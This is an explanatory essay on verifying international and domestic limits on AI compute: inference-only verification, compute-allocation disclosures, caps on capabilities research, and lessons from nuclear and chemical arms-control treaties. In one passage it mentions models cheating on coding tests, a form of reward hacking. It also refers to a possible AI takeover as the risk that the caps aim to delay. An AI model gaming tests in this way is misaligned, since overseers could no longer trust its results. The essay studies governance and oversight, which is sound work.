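Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, defines inference-only verification as a set of mechanisms to establish that monitored chips only run inference from permitted models. These mechanisms could support an international pause on training. The best-known plan for such a pause is Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Lui notes that Plan A would verify inference first and permit verified training later.

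Inference is easier to verify than training. The weights stay fixed, so inspectors can compare them with an approved copy. The work divides into many small jobs that inspectors can re-run separately. Cankaya thinks network taps could monitor an inference service in groups of a few hundred chips, whereas for training they might have to enclose the whole cluster or handle its much heavier internal traffic. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, he recommends starting with an inference-only demonstration.

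Zero-knowledge proofs are also more advanced for inference than for training. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a company commit to a model and prove that a given response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

Inspectors would need proofs for only a small sample of responses. Cankaya uses a published figure of about 803 chip-seconds per proof for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 100 of a data centre's 200,000 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of the day's responses broke the rules.

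*Notes on software based compute usage verification* discusses whether chip owners could use cryptography to prove that they are doing little besides a permitted computation, but suggests that this may be unnecessary. It may be simpler for the American and Chinese governments to put the chips in a data centre in Greenland and have a technician from each country set up each chip together. This would suit a small shared service, but seems much less practical for the millions of chips that companies already own in their own countries.

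### When a permitted model's outputs train another

The hard case for an inference-only agreement is a permitted model whose outputs become training data. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of growing inference depend crucially on whether developers use it to serve customers or as part of a training programme.

In the earlier distillation example, a parent model generates 10¹³ tokens with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a smaller model trains on them with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the parent is on the approved list and runs on monitored chips, it passes every check, because the operator has broken no rule about the computation. The weights match the approved copy, the re-runs match the records, and the traffic stays under the limit.

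The second model's training would have to take place elsewhere, but it needs few chips. About 1,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed could do it in 35 days. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the plan would let the United States be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at monitored sites. If a country had a million such chips, up to 15,000 could still be at unmonitored sites.

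An inference-only rule would still make it much harder to repeat the cycle of generation and training. In expert iteration, each newly trained model would not be on the approved list, so the next round of generation would have to move to hidden chips. In the earlier example, generation used 35,000 chips and the updates only 1,750. A cheat could instead use the permitted model for every round, but would probably gain less each time because that model's attempts would never improve. A cheat could therefore still copy a permitted model's abilities, and perhaps go somewhat beyond them, but sustained improvement would require many more hidden chips.

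Regulators could close more of the gap by examining what customers do with the outputs. In Cankaya's design, software in the secure environment could scan sampled text for signs of forbidden uses, and inspectors could search old records again as the software improved. But a request for a worked solution looks much the same whether the answer is for a student or for training a model. The check would also expose private conversations to more scrutiny.

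Another approach is to control the training data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof that fails if the developer swaps in an example from outside the permitted data. A rule could therefore exclude certain models' outputs from the permitted data, or require the developer to count the compute that produced them. This works only for training that the developer declares, because a developer using hidden chips would have no reason to produce a proof.

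Whether the rule must also track the data that inference produces therefore depends on whether it permits any training. If it bans all training and nearly every chip is at a monitored site, tracking the chips protects against most misuse of the outputs. If it permits some training, it should probably track the data too, because a company could otherwise generate huge amounts of training data as permitted inference and use it in a training run small enough to be legal.

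The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, among the properties that inspectors could verify now or soon. Cankaya expects these figures to be insufficient against covert development because they reveal so little about what the compute was used for. An ordinary chatbot company could report 99% inference and 1% training, but so could a company that used most of its inference to produce training data.

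More detailed totals would help. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes limiting research compute, gives an example disclosure in which a company uses 19% of its compute to serve customers and trains on the outputs from 2% of that. An auditor couldn't confirm the 2% from the chips alone, so the company would have to show which outputs went into its training data.

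### Whether to verify inference first

Supporters of starting with inference want to limit what governments would lose by agreeing to a pause. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, because the verification tools aren't ready. Once the tools were ready, the data centres could be turned back on. Barnett likewise treats disconnecting the chips as a last resort, since it would give up the economic benefits of inference. If inspectors could verify inference within a year or two, as supporters of Plan A hope, governments would have to give up much less.

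In a post of 1 December 2026, Lui cautions against putting all or most technical and political bets on inference-only verification. She doesn't think it is useless, nor does she argue that researchers should go straight to verifying training, which she describes as arguably more demanding. But verified training would allow some training to continue, which an inference-only agreement would not.

Barnett argues that governments should permit some training, such as runs that use little compute or are limited to narrow, safe domains. An inference-only agreement would have to forbid these runs on monitored chips or exempt some sites. Each exempt site would increase the number of chips that could be used to train on a permitted model's outputs, unless inspectors had another way to check what the site was doing.

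Plan A's supporters also want verified training eventually, so much of the dispute is about how heavily to invest in the first step. Inference seems the right place to start for an emergency pause, because the checks are simpler and a fixed list of models avoids most arguments about definitions. But if Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are right that even a prototype for verifying training is three years away, researchers need to start on it before inference verification works. Otherwise, governments could agree to a pause and be unable to permit even harmless training without giving up verification.

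## Counting compute by its purpose

A rule could instead cover all the compute a company uses to improve its models, whether for training or inference. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 take this approach. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, by the US think tank IFP's count, signed an open letter asking for ways to "pace" AI research, or control its speed. They believed AI systems would soon do most of that research. Under the proposals that followed, each company would sort its compute by purpose and publish the share used for each. Most of the proposals would also limit the share used to improve models.

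### From job log to public disclosure

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that companies should start by reporting how they allocate compute, before anyone agrees on a limit. A week later, Larsen and Dean published a procedure for producing these reports.

The company first logs every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, chip type and time. The other details it records depend on the kind of job.

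| Kind of job | What else the company logs |
|---|---|
| Research | The owner, the code and datasets, any AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started |
| Serving customers | The account, the model, the number of tokens, the transcript, and whether the data feeds into training |
| Internal inference | The same, plus any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The owner, the model, the number of tokens, the transcript, and the job it was monitoring |

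The company keeps no transcript if it has promised a customer not to retain data. In Larsen and Dean's mock-up of a log, one entry is for a research job that used 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, and it lists the job's owner, program and dataset.

The company then assigns each job to a category, partly with AI and partly by hand. The main division is between work that improves models' capabilities and work that doesn't. Spare chips and new racks not yet in use go into a separate category, idle compute.

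Next, the company converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on an H100. This can change the result a lot. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chip-hours on new chips for research and 150,000 on H100s for customers. Research is 40% of the raw chip-hours, but 57% of the converted total if each new chip counts as two H100s, and 62.5% if it counts as 2.5. Larsen and Dean would have companies publish the conversion ratios they used.

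Finally, an outside auditor checks the estimate and the company publishes it, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The company also describes around 30 projects that it says don't improve capabilities, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. If 10% of the compute labelled this way were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include a mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be only 45%, and a reader would still have to spot the mistake in the company's own description.

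Larsen and Dean want false reports to have consequences. They suggest that companies first publish the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later report them in financial disclosures or under a dedicated law with stronger penalties.

Their example shows how a company's compute might shift under a cap. The figures are illustrations, not measurements of a real company.

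| Use of compute | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the data later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the capabilities total, which falls from 66% to 20%. Most of the freed compute goes to serving paying customers, so the company could earn more in the short term, though it might fall behind competitors that accepted no cap.

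### What counts as a capabilities activity

Larsen and Dean count a job if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. This includes training better models, running experiments on algorithms, generating or filtering data, and any internal inference that supports such work. But they define the exempt research category as work with "minimal capabilities externalities", so a project with a very small effect could fit either description. They acknowledge that a precise definition is hard to write and think the details matter little as long as companies can't use the exempt category to make large gains in capability.

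Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, go further into the definition. They want it to meet three requirements:

1. Cutting the compute spent on capabilities activities should slow AI progress substantially.
2. This should remain true when companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the label.
3. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how much it improves a model.

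Counting the compute used for everything an AI company does would satisfy all three. Westover and Sheffield still exempt some activities, so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety and outsiders keep their access to new models. That access spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. The exemptions include narrow safety work and narrow product development. If these prove too hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping one or both exemptions, which would leave little exempt besides serving customers.

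They would rather count an activity that doesn't speed up AI progress than miss one that does. They don't worry much about how to classify work that uses very little compute. An engineer may develop a good idea in an afternoon with hardly any compute, but testing it on a large model takes a lot, and the test would count.

Under these proposals, which sort compute by purpose, an auditor would consider both the company's stated intent and what the work is likely to do for future models. This makes the definition harder to evade than one based on intent alone, but it requires the auditor to predict the results of research, which even the researchers may find difficult.

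### Work with more than one purpose

Safety research is probably the most contentious case. A team might build a program that catches models cheating on coding tests. The program makes models safer, but it also improves reinforcement learning, because cheating attempts no longer get high scores. Larsen and Dean would count this work toward capabilities, and Westover and Sheffield's preference for overcounting suggests they would too. Under a cap, the team would then have to compete for compute with the company's most profitable research. An overly broad definition could therefore discourage some of the most useful safety work.

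The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, avoids this judgement by requiring publication. Companies would use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. A company that used the 25% to improve its models would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. An auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

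This cleverly changes the incentive, but the field would still advance if the published research improved models. Companies might also keep their best production code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to tolerate even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it after seeing the results.

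Customer traffic is easier to classify if the company keeps good records. Larsen and Dean count the compute used to serve it if the company trains on it, even if another model paraphrases it first. For Cursor, which improves its coding model with customers' sessions, this rule could cover a large part of its serving compute. But if a company trains in June on conversations from January, its January disclosures were too low, so it would have to correct them or count the compute in June. The August proposal would forbid companies under a cap to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. That is much simpler to audit, but Cursor would have to stop training on customers' sessions.

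A training threshold can miss the compute that companies use to run AI coding agents. A coding agent may help to build the next model without producing any of that model's training data, in which case none of the agent's compute counts toward the model's total under the EU's rules. Larsen and Dean count internal coding agents as internal inference and then ask what each agent was working on. Their log links every research job to the agent that launched it, so an auditor can trace some of the agent's effects.

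An agent that fixes a billing page is developing a product, and one that rewrites the training software is improving capabilities, but some work does both. If an agent doubled the speed of the software that runs the model, customers would get cheaper answers, and a reinforcement-learning loop could generate twice as many attempts with the same chips. Westover and Sheffield's preference for overcounting suggests that the agent's compute should count, although most companies would probably call the job product development.

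Generation for reinforcement learning is the simplest of these cases. Larsen and Dean count it toward capabilities whenever it helps to make a better model, which it usually does. The company with the spread-out loop generated attempts on 35,000 chips for 100 days, which took 84 million chip-hours. Pre-training and updates together took about 46 million, assuming 40% utilisation as before. Generation is therefore almost two-thirds of the project's chip-hours, but just under half of its FLOP. All 130 million chip-hours would count toward capabilities, whichever machines performed the updates.

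### Fewer boundaries and more judgement

This removes most of the difficulties in adding up one model's training compute. A company can't lower its total by putting generation and updates in different buildings, or by saving the attempts as a dataset before training on them. Because the report gives the company's total over a fixed period, nobody has to decide when a run began or which model the compute belongs to. The total also includes experiments and failed runs, which used most of Olmo 3's chip-hours and which the EU's total can leave out.

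Lifland gives another reason to include experiments. If a rule delays only large training runs, researchers can keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the company can apply them all at once when training resumes. Lifland calls this build-up a software overhang and warns that other countries could steal the unused methods. A cap on all capabilities research would also slow the discoveries, which seems an advantage over a training threshold.

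A disclosure must cover rented compute and work done by contractors. Cursor's loop, for example, used chips that Fireworks AI operated, so a log of Cursor's own machines would not have included the generation. Lifland notes that auditors would have to establish that the compute they can see served the stated purposes and that the company has no other compute. Technical checks on declared work can help with both, but auditors can't use them to determine whether an experiment was meant to make a model safer or more capable.

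To determine what compute was used for, an auditor needs code, datasets, records of which agent launched which job, and probably interviews with staff. The AI Futures Project envisages auditors with the same access as privileged employees. Such auditors would see some of the industry's most valuable secrets, so companies have a legitimate reason to resist, and the auditors would need strong security of their own. If a contract forbids the company to keep a customer's data, an auditor also can't read the conversations later to check whether the "customer" was doing research for the company.

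Larsen and Dean argue that the basic procedure would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a strict cap would have a strong reason to misreport. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even with that incentive. If this means six percentage points of all compute, a company with a 15% cap could secretly be using 21%. That is 40% more than the cap allows but less than a third of the 66% in the uncapped example. The same error would matter much more for the 5% left over in the August proposal, because the company could more than double its research compute.

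### How much a cap would slow research

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, meaning the very rapid progress they expect once AI systems do most AI research. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use that year to negotiate a longer-lasting agreement.

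The AI Futures Project's August calculation assumed instead that the minimums would take effect only when AI could fully automate software engineering, and would leave 5% of compute for capabilities research. It also assumed that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5%, so the effective cap was about 10%. In both cases, the people who made the estimate also proposed the policy, and the results depend on forecasts of how quickly AI will speed up its own development. A delay of about a year therefore seems a reasonable guess, but only a guess, for a strict and early cap.

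Since the cap is a percentage, research compute can also grow again as the company buys chips. A company that cut capabilities research from 66% to 15% of its compute would be back to its original amount of research compute once it had 4.4 times as much compute in total. A fixed limit in chip-hours would avoid this but would treat large and small companies very differently. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that most of the delay from a constant percentage comes while models are still relatively weak, and that slowing down later would be more valuable. It thinks a limit set by independent risk assessors would be better if done well. But a percentage cap leaves officials less discretion, which makes it harder for a government to use the rule against a company it dislikes.

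### Criticism and rival limits

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes that limits on research inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but he thinks they "seem fairly easy to game". He would combine them with safety standards that companies must meet before going further and with limits on the speed of progress. The criticism is fair, and Larsen and Dean's view of their own basic procedure partly supports it. If anything, Leicht is too generous about measurement, because the purpose of chip-hours is hard to measure even though the chip-hours themselves are easy to count.

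IFP objects that "pacing" is vague and that nobody has settled which research activities it should cover. IFP would first identify the kinds of automated research that could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them, and only then encourage companies to move resources elsewhere. This would interfere less with ordinary research than a cap on everything that improves models, but auditors would have to judge each activity's danger as well as its purpose.

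Another option is a deployment lag, which would make a company wait some months before using a new model for its own AI research. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger prefers blocking internal use to moving compute around. In reply, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as similarly good or slightly better than lags. It would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag works better over the long term. A lag also requires auditors to determine what compute is used for. Lifland points out that they would have to separate internal jobs from customers' jobs and check that no customer was using the new model to do research for the company.

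Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. A regulator could set a minimum perplexity without counting compute. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would be good, but not as good as other proposals, partly because developers could game the measure. Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture progress made after pre-training. A reinforcement-learning loop could therefore make a model much more capable without breaking the limit.

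California may be the first to try a legal cap. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December 2026. From April 2027, it would limit the percentage of compute that the largest developers use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It would also impose a deployment lag. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the lag. It covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

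Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, estimate in *Analyzing SB 27* that it might gain a year "quite optimistically", but they have several concerns about enforcement. Independent verification of the reports on compute use would begin only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap. Each developer could choose how to measure its operations, so a company with several types of chip could pick the method that gave the lowest research share. A developer might also leave research to a start-up outside the cap and later benefit from the results.

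Their main worry is that the cap and the lag apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. They recommend removing or revising this exemption, which also brings back the problem of defining training compute. If one of the largest developers had a model like the one trained on practice solutions, it could use the model for research outside the cap only if generating those solutions didn't count as training.

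## Can a scheme be enforced without an agreed definition?

If California passed SB 27 with that exemption, a court could decide whether generating the practice solutions counted as training, and the developer would have to accept the answer. Two governments that had promised each other not to train models above some limit would have no such court. A sceptic could therefore argue that nobody can enforce a limit on frontier training until the parties agree on what frontier training is:

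1. To enforce a rule, someone must find that a party has broken it.
2. To find a breach, they need a criterion for what counts as one.
3. The parties must accept that criterion.
4. The parties accept no criterion of frontier training.
5. Therefore nobody can enforce a limit on frontier training.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Whether they are true depends on what the parties would have to agree on, which could be any of these:

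- The wording of the rule, such as a ban on "training above 10²⁶ FLOP".
- The counting rules, which determine whether generated attempts or synthetic data add to the total.
- A procedure for settling disputes, including who decides and what each side must disclose.

Two governments could sign the same wording but count training compute differently. They could also leave the counting rules open and agree on who will settle them later.

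No common criterion exists. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado counts statutes on the most capable models in three US states and the European Union, plus a draft federal definition in the House. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* shows that President Biden's order defined the models it covered partly by ability, including models that someone could easily modify to become dangerous. The United Nations brief on verification defines frontier AI by comparison with "today's most advanced models", so a model can drop out of the category without changing.

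But these rules differ mostly on borderline cases. Every compute threshold in force counts ordinary pre-training, so a company that pre-trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP exceeds them all. An inspector can find a breach with a criterion that settles the case at hand, even without a complete definition.

### A regulator with legal authority

Within one jurisdiction, a regulator can enforce a criterion that companies don't accept, because the law provides a procedure that binds them. In the EU, legislators wrote the AI Act, the Commission wrote the guidelines for counting compute, and the Court of Justice can overrule the Commission's reading. A company that disagrees can sue, but it can't opt out.

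Counting rules still matter, because a company can't reliably obey a limit if it can't tell whether it is over it. A court might well refuse to uphold a fine if a reasonable reading of the rule put the company below the threshold. Vague counting rules therefore weaken enforcement close to the threshold but make little difference far above it.

Governments can also act without a statutory definition. In June 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, federal officials in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Naming particular models avoids questions about how to count training compute, but companies cannot predict which models officials will single out next.

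Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* argues that policy design matters more than which definition is technically correct. That seems right for a regulator that can fix its mistakes, but it is less reassuring for a treaty, which governments may need years to amend.

Enforcement can also begin before any breach. The United Nations brief describes a system in which developers notify a government before training a highly capable model, and compute providers check for the notification before they grant access to large numbers of chips. A provider that refuses access prevents the training without accusing anyone of a breach. The provider still needs a way to decide which customers to check, but the size of the order may be enough.

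### A test ban with no definition in it

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is the closest thing to a ban without a definition among agreements between rival states. Its parties promise not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but the treaty does not define "nuclear explosion".

The negotiators deliberately left a technical definition out of the treaty. American officials thought one was unnecessary and probably troublesome, according to the US government's analysis of the treaty, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*. The State Department later said that a detailed list of permitted and forbidden activities would have created loopholes, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

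The negotiators also refused to make the ban depend on the purpose of an explosion. China wanted to keep the option of peaceful nuclear explosions, but the other delegations objected that any nuclear explosion could have military benefits, so a state could run a weapons test and call it peaceful. An AI treaty that defined training by intent would create the same loophole. The test-ban negotiators also rejected a ban on preparing for a test, partly because preparations were too hard to define and too costly to verify.

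The parties shared a definition, but it was outside the text. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that the negotiators agreed to ban any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, meaning one in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger round. The United States also put on record the activities it would continue, including experiments that stay below that point and laser fusion of millimetre-sized pellets.

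Even this understanding is disputed when it comes to hydronuclear tests, which release very little nuclear energy, equivalent to anything from a few grams to hundreds of pounds of explosive. The treaty's American critics argued that Russia considered such tests legal and had carried them out. Its supporters replied that the negotiating record showed Russia agreeing to ban them. Critics also pointed out that nobody could detect the smallest tests from abroad, so neither side could prove its case with measurements.

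In the most serious recent accusation, the US under secretary of state for arms control, DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, accused China of a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. This accusation has nothing to do with definitions. China allegedly hid the explosions by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground chamber to weaken the seismic signal. A second American official added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a "probable explosion" of magnitude 2.75.

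China denied the charge. Robert Floyd (2026), who heads the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network, confirmed that the network had detected two very small events twelve seconds apart. But the network can identify nuclear explosions only if they are equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, so the data could not show what caused them.

A secret explosion of that kind would break the ban under anyone's definition, so the two governments are disputing whether one happened. The treaty's on-site inspections might have settled this, but they can't begin until the treaty enters into force, and nine of the required ratifications are still missing. A better definition of "explosion" would not help, because the parties lack a working procedure for establishing the facts.

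An accuser also needs other countries to believe it. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, a briefing for that year's review of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, were certain that the non-aligned states would not criticise China because of American claims. If the United States wants many countries to impose consequences together, those states' acceptance matters more than China's.

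North Korea shows how far enforcement can go without the offender's agreement. When it tested a nuclear device in 2009, it had not signed the test ban, which was not in force. The UN Security Council responded with financial sanctions and a call for cargo inspections. The Council had no difficulty establishing that a test had taken place, but it could not impose consequences strong enough to prevent four more. DiNanno's statement quotes the strategist Fred Iklé, who argued in 1961 that only the political and military consequences of detection determine whether a violator gains.

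The test ban is a poor model for a compute limit in two respects. Its negotiators could agree on a physical event that either happens or doesn't, whereas negotiators of a compute limit could reasonably draw the boundaries of training in several ways. The test ban also sets a limit of zero, so inspectors don't have to keep a total. A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP permits a great deal of training, so inspectors must establish how much took place.

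### A limit of 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, had this problem. It prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, and both governments accepted that number. But American seismologists measured ground shaking and had to convert it to kilotons with a formula that depended on the rock beneath the test site.

Some Soviet tests seemed to be around 300 kilotons, twice the 150-kiloton limit. In 1977 the Carter administration adjusted the formula for estimating yields to allow for differences in geology, and the same tests then appeared to comply. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* suggested that this was a way to explain away violations. The Reagan administration later said the Soviet Union had likely violated the treaty. But Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*,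 concluded that American analysts had overestimated the Soviet yields by neglecting the geology, and that the claims of cheating were wrong. When the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reviewed the question in 1988, statistical studies of the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

So the two governments agreed on the wording and the limit, but still spent years on an accusation that probably came from a conversion factor. The apparent excess was roughly a factor of two, similar to the gap between the two totals for the company with the reinforcement-learning loop.

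Better instruments offered a way to resolve the dispute. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science* from the time of the debate, describes an alternative to distant seismology, an American technique called CORRTEX that measures the explosion's shock wave on site. The comparison with AI fails here because each Soviet test had one true yield, which a better measurement could get closer to. The example company has two correct totals, and no instrument can show which one a treaty refers to.

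### "Tested in an ABM mode"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 let the United States and the Soviet Union defend only small areas against each other's long-range missiles. Some of its limits were easy to apply, such as the cap of 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles at each site, which the other side could count by satellite.

The ABM Treaty allowed other defences, such as those against aircraft or shorter-range missiles, but prohibited both sides from testing them "in an ABM mode", a phrase it didn't define. The United States issued its own definition when it signed. The two sides took six more years to produce a joint one, the *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI* (1978). It came from the Standing Consultative Commission, which they had set up to discuss such questions.

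Under the statement, a launcher counts as tested in an ABM mode once someone has used it to launch an ABM interceptor. A radar on other duties doesn't count merely because a long-range missile passed through its field of view. Drafters of an AI agreement must similarly decide whether serving customers counts as training if the company later happens to train on some of the conversations. If a radar's status remained in doubt, the two sides promised to find a mutually acceptable answer, which gave each of them a veto.

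The two sides also avoided some ambiguous cases altogether. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985), neither would launch certain missiles at a test range while air-defence equipment was operating there. If an unidentified aircraft forced an exception, the side that made it had to notify the other within thirty days. An AI treaty could copy this by forbidding operators to serve customers and generate training data on the same chips. Operators would lose the savings from using idle chips in a training loop, but inspectors would have fewer mixed-use sites to assess.

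By the 1990s, the original understanding of a "strategic" missile no longer fit the technology. It had included a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres, but China now had a land-based missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres, and the United States wanted to build regional defences against missiles like it. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* reports that the United States proposed to restrict only interceptors that had demonstrated they could destroy a target travelling faster than 5 kilometres a second. Russia wanted a limit of 3 kilometres a second and wanted to count untested capability as well.

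These numbers corresponded to particular weapons. Russia also proposed to treat any interceptor faster than 3 kilometres a second as an ABM weapon, which would have ruled out two designs that the US Navy was considering but not the Army's main system, which reached about 2.8. Governments would probably argue about training compute in a similar way. A country whose companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning would gain if the count excluded the compute used to generate outputs during training.

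Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), reached after about four years of talks, a regional defence would not count as tested in an ABM mode if its interceptor never exceeded 3 kilometres a second and its targets never exceeded 5 kilometres a second or a range of 3,500 kilometres. The parties left the old definition unchanged. They also agreed on limits for the targets used to test faster interceptors, but each country would still judge for itself whether such a system complied. By April 2000 the Clinton administration had not submitted the agreements to the Senate, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

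A safe zone would suit AI well, because most companies could stay inside it and ignore the disputed cases. For instance, governments could agree that a developer complies if the total its chips could have computed in a year is below the limit. But AI negotiators could not take four years to agree on a safe zone. Anson Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, which would be a factor of 10,000 over four years.

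The same treaty also produced a dispute over a rule whose wording was clear. New early-warning radars had to stand on a country's borders and face outward, but the Soviet Union built one deep in its interior, near Krasnoyarsk. The commission that handled disputes could not impose sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017), so the United States applied its own. In 1988, the United States declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until the Soviets dismantled the radar, and threatened to call the radar a material breach, which would have given Washington legal grounds to leave the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). The Soviet government admitted the violation the following year.

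The United States made that finding alone, and the Soviet Union rejected it at first. But the parties had accepted the wording long before, which made the Soviet denial hard to sustain.

### Defining chemical weapons by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention takes the approach that the test-ban negotiators rejected. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and keeps only types and quantities that fit that purpose. A water-treatment plant can therefore legally keep the chlorine it needs, even though the treaty bans using chlorine in a bomb.

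A definition based on purpose alone would give inspectors little to check, so the Chemical Weapons Convention adds three lists of chemicals. Factories that make listed chemicals above certain amounts must declare them and accept inspections. The ban also covers unlisted chemicals. Governments added the Novichok nerve agents to the lists only after an attack in England in 2018, but using them as weapons was already illegal.

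An AI treaty could likewise combine a broad ban on developing dangerous models with a list of activities that developers must declare. The list could include pre-training above a certain size and any loop that sends new weights to generating sites. Governments could update the list without renegotiating the ban.

The comparison with chemical weapons is weakest when it comes to judging purpose. Nerve agents have almost no civilian use, so a large stock of one is strong evidence that it is meant for weapons. AI companies all routinely try to make their models more capable, and the same training run can produce a model that is useful to both a bank and a weapons programme. A list of training methods could also be out of date within a year, whereas a listed chemical does not change. The comparison holds somewhat better for quantity, since few harmless projects need 10²⁶ FLOP.

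### What rivals would need to agree on

These cases support only part of the sceptic's argument. For a flagrant breach, rivals need shared wording and some evidence, and the accused government doesn't have to agree that it cheated. For cases near a limit, they also need counting rules, or at least a quick way to make them.

The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) relies on a coalition led by the United States and China, but the two governments are far from joint counting rules. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit, while Washington had issued no parallel statement. Researchers from both countries and elsewhere have gone further than officials. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn broad goals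 into concrete claims that inspectors can check. A claim such as "these chips ran only this model" does not require agreement on what frontier training is.

An agreed definition would not by itself make a treaty enforceable either. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation are not verifiable today, but would be after five years of serious effort. During those years, verification may be a bigger obstacle to a treaty than the definition.

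### Substitutes for a definition

One substitute for an agreed definition is a broad rule that counts every operation on a company's chips, so that nobody can lower a total by calling training something else. But 10,000 H100 chips serving customers at 20% of their top speed perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days, so at the draft treaty's limit the rule would shut down ordinary chatbot services. A higher limit would avoid this, but a company with few customers could then use nearly the whole allowance for training.

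Another approach is a presumption that the company can rebut. Under the AI Act, for instance, the maker of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one, using criteria that include benchmark performance and number of users. The compute figure determines who has to produce the evidence, and the Commission can correct errors in either direction by ruling on the individual model.

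The Institute for Law & AI draws a parallel with American drug regulation, where a company that makes a generic drug can get a lighter review by showing that its product is similar enough to an approved one. A regulator could likewise compare a new model with today's leading models instead of relying on its compute history.

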